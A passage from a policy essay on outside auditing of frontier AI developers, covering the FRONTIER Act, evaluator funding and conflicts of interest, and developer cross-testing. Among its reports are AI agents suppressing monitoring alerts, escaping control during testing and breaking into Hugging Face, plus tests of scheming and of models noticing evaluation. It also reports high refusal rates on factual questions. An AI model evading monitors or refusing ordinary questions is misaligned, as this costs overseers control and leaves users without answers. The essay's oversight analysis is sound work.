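Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registry helps buyers find auditors and check the auditors' credentials, but it creates little demand if nobody has to buy an audit.

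### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a stronger national system in the FRONTIER Act. They introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two levels of outside checking. A frontier developer counts as "large" if, over a three-year period, it has revenues above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year it would have to hire an auditor to check whether it had complied with its own published safety framework. A developer counts as "very large" if it has revenues above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), which the bill requires to have a license from the Commerce Department.

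The IVO would have to decide whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. This matters because a company can easily comply with a vague framework. If a framework promises only that managers "may consider" delaying a dangerous model, an auditor who checks only compliance will find no breach when the company releases the model the next day, but an IVO could report that the framework is inadequate.

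Under the bill, the IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to refer it within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

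METR and Apollo have no such authority behind their findings. The government could also read an IVO's full report on request, unlike in Illinois, and could review redactions that looked too broad.

The standard IVOs would apply is debatable, however. Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. On a simple reading, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, though few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster. IVOs would propose their own ways of measuring risk, and the Commerce Department could refuse to license any IVO whose methods were too permissive.

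The company would also choose which licensed IVO to hire. Suppose each of three IVOs has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw, independently of the others. A company that picked one at random would get a favorable report 20% of the time. If it could learn beforehand how each would judge the case, the chance that at least one would give a favorable report is

$$1-(1-0.2)^3 \approx 0.49$$

or about 49%. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, but honest IVOs can still differ in how strict they are.

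Fathom (2026) argues that competition among independent verification organizations (IVOs) would help, because they could improve their methods and the government could revoke the license of one whose work proved unreliable. Fathom has promoted this model for years, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of an earlier version of California's law. Fathom also wants the federal government to have more tools for acting before a catastrophe is imminent.

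Competition works best when customers can see who does the job well. Suppose a careless IVO approves models that together have a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, so the IVO would probably appear to have a good record. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Commerce Department order extra assessments to test an IVO's findings.

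The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries resulting from their willful misconduct. Without some protection, a small nonprofit could hardly risk taking the job, since a single claim could run to billions of dollars. But auditors in other industries are careful partly because they fear being sued, and IVOs would have to be kept careful mainly by the threat of losing their license.

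A top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to make AI companies submit their technology to third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill's prospects changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The current version will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

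The rewrite could decide whether the Illinois audits happen. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the original version would stop states from imposing new obligations on third-party auditing, and lists SB 315 among the laws that version targeted. Politico reported that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What the outsider checks | When it applies | Who picks the outsider |
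|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | Models with systemic risk | Since 2025 | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law, every year | From January 1, 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Whatever an optional audit covers | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | The developer, if it wants an audit |
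| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | One year after enactment, if Congress passes it | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | Very large frontier developers | Whether the precautions are adequate | One year after an IVO with capacity gets a license | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an agreement on advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

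The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with evaluators to it. But OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, so it might have made similar agreements anyway.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments can also sue developers under laws unrelated to audits. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a legal claim about conduct that harms a whole community.

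OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson mentioned "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps the company had taken since the incident, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). So OpenAI is already using outside evaluators' work in its public defense.

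The complaint includes information that the evaluators had neither the time nor the mandate to gather. METR and Redwood had six days to study one incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint doesn't show that all of these self-reported cases were serious. Bonta's office had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. Courts can enforce a subpoena, whereas outside evaluators can only ask for documents.

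Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. He also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes the request that probably matters most to evaluators, an order requiring OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place. If the court grants it, someone with technical expertise will have to check that OpenAI has complied.

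The suit could also make companies less open with outsiders. Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, along with its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Lawyers at other developers might decide it is safer not to write such things down or show them to evaluators. But Bonta also accused OpenAI of misleading the public, so a company that discloses less while claiming to be safe also takes a legal risk. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was filed.

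### Government testers as competitors

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test for many of the same dangers as METR, SecureBio and Apollo, but they have some advantages that a nonprofit can't match. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester may need to compare its answers with classified information about how these weapons work. Governments can give that information to staff with security clearances. They can also learn from intelligence agencies what hostile groups are trying to do, which helps them choose realistic tests.

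In February 2025, the British government announced that its institute would work with the defense ministry's science laboratory, and with the Home Office on how criminals use AI. The American center's public role is more limited. The Commerce Department announced the center in June 2025 and assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with defense and intelligence agencies.

Despite their legal status, the two institutes have relied on voluntary agreements with developers, so their access has been limited. The UK institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. METR's team at Anthropic now has far more time and sees far more of the company.

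Governments may also be able to publish less of what they find than outside organizations can. A tester who learns from a secret document that a model's answer is correct can't explain how they know. A developer may also have shared information in confidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs' reports to the government would be exempt from public-records requests, though companies would have to publish redacted versions. A reader who learns only that a government tested a model and allowed its release can't tell whether the testers found no problems or found one and judged it acceptable. Since Anthropic can't veto METR's assessments, the public may learn more from METR even if the government knows more.

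Comparing companies is awkward for a government as well. In September 2025, the American center published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found DeepSeek's behind in performance and security. The finding may be correct, but the US government wants American companies to win. The finding would be more convincing if the center were equally willing to publish a ranking of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on how well they control their models.

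Government institutes seem most likely to take over tests that require secret information, while outsiders keep an advantage in work the public must be able to check. The two do not always compete. The American center hired SecureBio to develop tests, and the UK institute paid for an outside review of its methods.

### Does a government client make evaluators independent?

A group paid by a government has less reason to worry about offending a developer. This matters because evaluating a frontier company can be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The UK institute's £64,000 contract for a review of its methods would have covered about a fifth of that. If governments want evaluators to manage without free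 credits from developers, they will have to pay much more than they have for some of this work.

Government clients also change their priorities. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

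An evaluator that specialized in testing whether models discriminate would have lost both governments as potential clients within four months, however good its work was. SecureBio was luckier because both governments kept biological weapons on their lists. METR and Apollo study loss of control, which is harder to demonstrate before it happens, so an official who took the phrase "demonstrable risks" literally could decide not to fund them.

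Unlike a developer, a government has no product of its own to protect in most of these assessments, and it usually has to publish notices of the contracts it awards. But a change of government can close several programs at once, whereas a developer that dislikes a finding can end only its own arrangement with an evaluator. Laws like SB 315 are less exposed to this risk because they create demand for audits without a budget that officials can cut, though they let the developer choose its auditor. The Commission's power to appoint experts under the AI Act avoids that problem, but an evaluator that relied on it would need the Commission to keep appointing it.

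An evaluator with contracts from several governments, some foundation money and access to more than one developer would be harder to pressure than one with a single large client. SecureBio already has contracts on both sides of the Atlantic and an agreement with Anthropic, but that agreement requires Anthropic's approval before SecureBio publishes.

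## Who pays evaluators, and how payment affects independence

Government contracts pay for little outside evaluation so far. METR, for example, gets a small part of its income from its contract with the European AI Office. Evaluators get most of their money from donors, investors, customers or the developers themselves, and each source puts different pressure on them.

### Donors, investors and clients

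METR is funded by donations. On its website, it thanks The Audacious Project (a funding initiative run from TED), several large foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals such as Dylan Field, who runs the software company Figma. It takes no money from AI companies, and it can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers or gifts made at their direction. This removes one conflict of interest, since many of these employees own shares in the company METR assesses. But an outside investor in the same company could lose just as much from an unfavorable report.

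Fortune reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, toward a goal of $13 million, and that its donors included current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage argued that such people know where the problems are and want more accountability. These donations pose less risk to AVERI than they would to METR, because AVERI mostly works on standards and policy and doesn't plan to be the auditor.

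METR's income has grown quickly. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors often pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR in October 2024, more than its total contributions for that year, so some of that grant must have counted toward other years. If donors pay the $71 million over three years, METR will get about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times its 2024 contributions.

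A nonprofit can also depend too much on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. METR's *Why donate?* says METR protects its independence by relying on a wide range of donors, which makes it easier to cope with losing any one of them. A foundation has no model to sell, though, so it has less reason than a developer to want a favorable finding.

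Other evaluators are companies. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do work in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Apollo has investors and sells its monitoring product, Watcher. Goodfire sells its interpretability expertise and software. Customers outside the AI industry can make an evaluator less dependent on developers, but investors expect growth, and developers are some of the richest potential customers.

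Accenture has the most direct financial tie, because Anthropic pays it for the work of Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic justified the payment by saying the work was important and urgent, and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". In a pool, several companies or donors would pay into one fund, and someone else would decide which evaluators to hire.

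| Organization | Main sources of money | A pressure that could bias its work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small EU contract | Needs developers' permission to see internal models and records |
| Transluce | Donations | Hopes for a second, broader assessment at OpenAI |
| AVERI | Donations, some from developers' employees | Donors may have a stake in the companies its standards would cover |
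| Apollo | Investors and sales of Watcher | Sells monitoring while assessing a developer's monitoring |
| Vals AI | Investors | Needs to grow, and may want developers as customers |
| Goodfire | Investors and customers | Helps OpenAI's researchers fix the models it examines |
| Accenture | Clients, including Anthropic | Sells services built on Anthropic's models |

An article in Tech Policy Press called the funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable" because many are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess. METR's new commitments weaken that argument in METR's case, but they do little for a smaller group without its reputation.

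### Staff and the size of the task

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC, while the leading developers employ thousands. Its website lists 25 technical staff. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Putting a team of six into each of the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, almost as many as its website lists. METR couldn't easily share staff between companies either, because the team at Anthropic has to work separately from the rest of METR.

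METR could probably afford larger teams. AVERI's $13 million goal was meant to cover 14 employees for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, a team of six costs about $2.8 million a year, and four such teams about $11 million. METR's $71 million would fund all four for roughly six years if METR spent it on nothing else.

Hiring is likely to be harder. An evaluator needs people who can find the flaw in a developer's safety argument, and developers want to hire the same people and can offer them shares. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, which shows that an evaluation company can grow fast when it has money. But it mainly builds benchmarks, which many good engineers can learn to do.

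METR could also now afford to pay for computing time it used to get free, which would make it more independent. The credits OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, or about 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024. However, METR can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's incident records unless the company agrees.

### Dependence without payment

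Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but they also give OpenAI a way to keep out someone it finds difficult, and outsiders would have trouble telling why a person was rejected.

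Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will also be writing up its first findings while it still needs OpenAI's agreement on the details of the second assessment, planned for early 2027. Transluce's staff can notice this dependence even if nobody at OpenAI makes a threat.

METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. NDTV reported that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after SecureBio finishes reviewing part of the August risk report. Anthropic can therefore read the review before deciding whether to grant either.

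Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic treats new evaluators more strictly than those it knows. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. A new evaluator therefore has to satisfy Anthropic before it can publish freely, though this may be sensible for a company worried about leaks.

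Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends on what happens to an auditor after an unfavorable report. "Is my business going to dry up?" he asked. A nonprofit that charges nothing faces a similar risk, because if developers deny it access, it has little to publish or show its donors. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the Frontier Risk Report.

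Personal ties can also affect independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

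Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked or studied together. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at a developer might leave almost nobody qualified. METR could still keep people with close personal ties off a particular assessment and publish how many it excluded. Its policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

An evaluator may also hope to work for a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period that stops evaluators from moving straight from one developer's offices to a rival's protects the first developer's secrets. Reuters reported that companies had also discussed keeping evaluators from working inside two labs at once. The public would benefit more from a ban on evaluators taking a job at the company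 they have just assessed.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so managers can't keep a bad result from the board. Transluce will publicly report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

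Technology can also make evaluators less dependent on developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind's researchers, Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. An evaluator normally has to trust the developer not to study its questions and train a model on them. Hiding the prompts removes the need for that trust, but the evaluator still needs Google's permission to run the test.

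### Apollo's monitoring product

Apollo is selling its own monitoring system, Watcher, while it assesses whether OpenAI's monitors can detect a model's subversive reasoning.

This could bias Apollo in either direction. If it finds that agents often evade their developer's monitors, companies that use those agents have more reason to buy Watcher. But Apollo also needs developers' cooperation for its research, so it might hesitate to embarrass one. It could also learn how to improve its own product from OpenAI's systems, even if nobody copies anything deliberately.

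Apollo has some protection against this through a separate product team, board seats reserved for directors independent of its funders, and published norms on conflicts of interest. But the separation doesn't extend to the top of the company. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn, the chief executive, under both leadership and "Monitoring & Product". To reassure readers, Apollo could keep everyone who works on Watcher away from OpenAI's monitoring records and say so in its reports.

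Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI creates a less obvious conflict. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the pilot builds on this joint work, which included tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert control. If OpenAI used methods that Apollo had helped to study, Apollo would partly be judging its own earlier advice. Auditors in other industries call this a self-review threat. The earlier work also makes Apollo better qualified, so the best remedy may be to have someone else check that part of its report.

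Transluce has a milder version of the problem. It says developers have used its tools to align models such as Claude 4, so if Transluce assessed one of those models, it could partly be assessing its own tools.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Accenture's conflict is simpler and probably larger. Before the evaluation deal, Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude across their organizations. Accenture earns money when those clients trust Claude. If its evaluators concluded that Claude was unsafe, another part of Accenture would have to explain the finding to clients it had advised to buy Claude.

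Accenture's size gives it some independence. It has many clients and could survive losing Anthropic, whereas a small evaluator might not survive losing its main client. It also has a reputation to protect in every other industry it serves. But a large firm can still have strong reasons to please a business partner it could survive losing.

The safeguards announced so far address the payment more than the joint business. Anthropic disclosed that it pays Accenture and wants that to change in the long term. Pooled funding would remove the fee, but Accenture would still profit from selling Claude. Separating Faculty's evaluators from the staff who sell Claude would help, particularly if the evaluators' pay and promotion didn't depend on the joint business. Anthropic could also ask an evaluator with no such joint business to repeat part of the work.

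### What counts as independent?

Anthropic's own test of independence is that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could arguably pass, since losing one client is unlikely to threaten its business. METR clearly passes the financial part of the test, but its reliance on free tokens and on Anthropic's internal systems looks a lot like operational dependence.

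The open letter that more than 100 researchers published on September 18 set a stricter standard, under which an evaluator's other business with the company it evaluates counts against its independence. Accenture doesn't meet this standard. A firm that sells evaluations alongside other services might have to choose between them. That could be a loss, because large consultancies have the staff to do work that METR is too small to do. Still, the stricter standard seems better suited to a public audit, because it accounts for what the evaluator could gain from a favorable finding, which can be a lot even if the evaluator doesn't depend on the company.

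AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can see who paid for what, the access Transluce had, and the limits that affected its conclusions. Transluce's six weeks of work also exceed the 20 business days that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs.

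Such disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator more independent. If a developer chose the evaluator, approved the team and decided whether to invite the evaluator back, disclosing all of this wouldn't remove the pressure on the evaluator. Research on auditors in another industry suggests how much could change if the developer lost some of that control.

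### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement.

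Researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, so the factories no longer chose their own, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the factories soon afterwards, so an auditor who invented a reading might get caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

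Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. The researchers' own measurements put the true share at 59%. So out of 100 factories, 93 would get a clean report, and at least 52 of those would be over the limit. An honest factory gained little from a clean report, because most clean reports were false. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

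Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between factories, and the dirtiest factories cut the most. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character.

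Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements each contributed. Central payment alone might have a much smaller effect than all the changes combined.

### What would work for AI

Of the changes researchers made in Gujarat, central payment is the easiest to copy. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and a body they don't control could hire the evaluators. METR's donors already do part of this by paying for assessments whose results they don't choose. But Anthropic and OpenAI still select their own evaluators, and selection was the other half of what the researchers changed.

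The new audit laws let developers choose their own auditors, as the factories did. Rules against fees that depend on the result should prevent the most blatant abuses, but an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract.

Random assignment would address this worry and would stop developers from looking for the most lenient auditor. But it needs several qualified candidates, and the field is small. Few evaluators could examine a biological risk assessment, and perhaps fewer could examine a training run for signs of scheming. A fund could check the two or three groups qualified for each task for conflicts of interest and then choose one at random, so that even with only two candidates, neither could win the job by being more lenient.

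Developers would object to giving people they hadn't chosen access to their most sensitive systems. They could keep a limited right to reject someone on security grounds, if they gave a written reason that a third party could review. Switching evaluators every year would waste time, because each new team has to learn the company's systems, so assignments might have to last two or three years.

Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI evaluations. A technician can remeasure particles in a chimney with an accepted method, but no such method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its developer, so two competent teams could honestly disagree. A second team could still check parts of an evaluation by recounting the answers to an employee survey, drawing its own sample of logs, or deciding independently which test runs involved cheating. Such checks can find real errors,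 as when METR discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no.

Biased auditing is also harder to detect when there are so few frontier developers to audit. With hundreds of factories, the researchers could see that suspiciously many readings fell just under the limit. Anthropic privately estimated that AI had slightly less than doubled its pace of research, which was also just under a threshold, but a single estimate doesn't prove bias. A biased auditor of frontier developers could work for years before anyone found a pattern in the results.

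The factories in Gujarat had a regulator that could punish them, so an honest report could lead to a penalty. METR can publish an honest report on Anthropic, but it can't fine the company. Better incentives for evaluators would probably make their findings more accurate before making developers any safer.

### Do evaluators end up serving the companies?

Some critics argue that evaluation groups help the companies more than the public. In their view, donors and taxpayers fund testing that developers would otherwise have to pay for, and developers can then point to an outside check while giving up almost nothing. These critics also say that evaluation reverses the burden of proof, because developers carry on until someone shows that a model is dangerous, when they should first have to show that it is safe.

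Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it, so presenting METR as a meaningful check could weaken the case for real oversight. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over the findings of the METR team working inside the company, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

The evaluators' best reply is that oversight needs evidence and trained people, whoever runs it. METR argues that the world needs early warnings based on evidence and ways to verify what developers are doing. Without METR's work, outsiders wouldn't know that Anthropic's public report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A legislature that wants to require audits also needs people able to do them, and evaluators who have spent years inside these companies would make such a law much easier to put into practice.

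Some groups also support rules the companies might not choose. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that will require audits from 2028, according to MINT Research. Transluce wrote that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight", which is close to what critics want evaluators to admit.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that evaluation is useless to the public, but it is weaker on the burden of proof. In its claim reviews, METR asks the developer to make the case for safety first. But in May 2026 METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, then supplied enough of its own to agree with the conclusion. Anthropic got a favorable verdict that its own report hadn't justified. METR was right to say what it believed, and it disclosed the problem, but a regulator might have sent the report back.

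The critics' strongest evidence may be that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment. If the law had required a completed assessment, Anthropic would have had to wait for Apollo or find another evaluator. As things stood, Apollo could protect its credibility by declining, but it could not delay the release.

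## How the work could be taken over

An outside safety organization can lose its work without closing. A developer can copy its tests, hire its staff, buy it or control the terms of its access. A consultancy or a government can win contracts that would otherwise have gone to the organization. These forms of absorption don't all do the same damage.

If OpenAI ran METR's time-horizon tasks on every new model and published the results, METR would lose a technical task. It might not mind, since it set out to design tests that others could run. It could still rerun the tasks and object if OpenAI had counted cheating as success. But if OpenAI could also stop METR from publishing that objection, METR would have lost its independent judgment, and outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI's account of the result.

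### Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. If developers did this regularly, outside organizations would add less by comparing released models.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. An auditor agent invented scenarios from 250 starting prompts and played the user. It was built on a version of Opus 4 that complies with any request. Opus 4 also scored the conversations, about 1,000 of 32 turns and 250 longer ones, in most cases without being told which model had been tested.

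Overall, o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users do harm, such as by giving advice on planning terrorist attacks, often after only a direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But o3's lead depended partly on the test, since it did no better than the Claude models when a second agent investigated each model 50 times without prepared scenarios.

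OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 protected a secret password as well as o3 but were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training). On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

Neither company tested the other's models under quite the same conditions as its own. Anthropic used a text-only scaffold that its staff had optimized for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts. One of OpenAI's tests used attack prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, which probably made Claude look better. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

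A company that tests a rival has a motive to make it look bad. It also has a motive to be lenient, because the rival is testing its models at the same time. Anthropic's praise for o3 is some evidence against the first bias. Leniency is harder to rule out, though both companies published unflattering results.

The exercise was also limited to public models, and Anthropic could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning. By the time the results came out on August 27, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. Anthropic expected such joint work to remain a small part of its safety testing, because it requires a lot of organizing and skill with unfamiliar models. The two companies don't seem to have run a second joint exercise in 2026. Even the first had some outside help, since Anthropic thanked Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn for facilitating it.

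### Petri and its move to a nonprofit

Anthropic's testing tool Petri is a stronger example of copying because it doesn't need a rival's cooperation. It works much like the auditor agent in the joint exercise, but researchers only have to describe a scenario, such as an office assistant finding evidence of fraud, in ordinary language. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.

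When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it published a comparison of 14 models on 111 of these scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring about 0.15 for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). GPT-5 did very slightly worse, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 0.4.

Anthropic's tool ranked Anthropic's newest model first. The result may be right, and other researchers can repeat it because the tool is public. However, Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about being tested, which complicates a close comparison. It also called the whole evaluation "very provisional". Some findings were odd, such as models sometimes trying to report a fictional employer for harmless acts like putting sugar in candy.

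Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit that now develops it (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 8, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see Petri's results as "neutral and credible". That a developer built a good comparison tool and then decided an outsider should own it is good evidence that developers don't gain outside organizations' credibility by copying their work.

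Meridian, the new owner, inherits Anthropic's choices about what to test and how to score it. Meridian can change them, and version 3.0 makes this easier by separating the auditor from the model under test. An add-on called Dish lets testers run a model with the instructions and software it has in real use, so that it is less likely to recognize a test.

Developers have continued to make comparisons in 2026, but each company has done so alone. Anthropic published new comparisons with Petri 2.0 in January and used Petri to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with competitors' models in February. The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research, so a developer's tool can also make outside testing cheaper.

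A developer that keeps control of a tool can shut it down for business reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* describes a service that let customers test other companies' models on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI scheduled the platform to shut down on November 30, 2026.

### Buying an evaluator

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* described an attempt to buy Goodfire, one of the groups that now work inside OpenAI. It reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer as they tried to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches.

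*OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that a senior OpenAI executive suggested either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial deal. OpenAI did not buy the company. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

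The suggested price was more than four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation, which Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reported in February. It was also about 70 times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in 2026. Donors are very unlikely to outbid a frontier developer that badly wants an evaluation company.

But Goodfire's current work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is not a typical evaluator. If OpenAI had bought it, the public would have lost little independent judgment. Other developers could have lost more, since OpenAI might have kept the technology for itself. Anthropic, which invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, would have been in an awkward position.

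Goodfire's refusal also suggests a commercial reason for evaluators to stay independent. A company owned by OpenAI will struggle to sell its services to Anthropic or Google. This incentive lasts only while several developers are buying, and a high enough offer could still outweigh it.

No developer appears to have bought METR, Apollo, Transluce or Redwood. METR, Transluce and Redwood are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders who could sell them. Apollo gave up that protection when it became a company, and its two independent board seats would be a minority on a board of six.

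### Hiring the people

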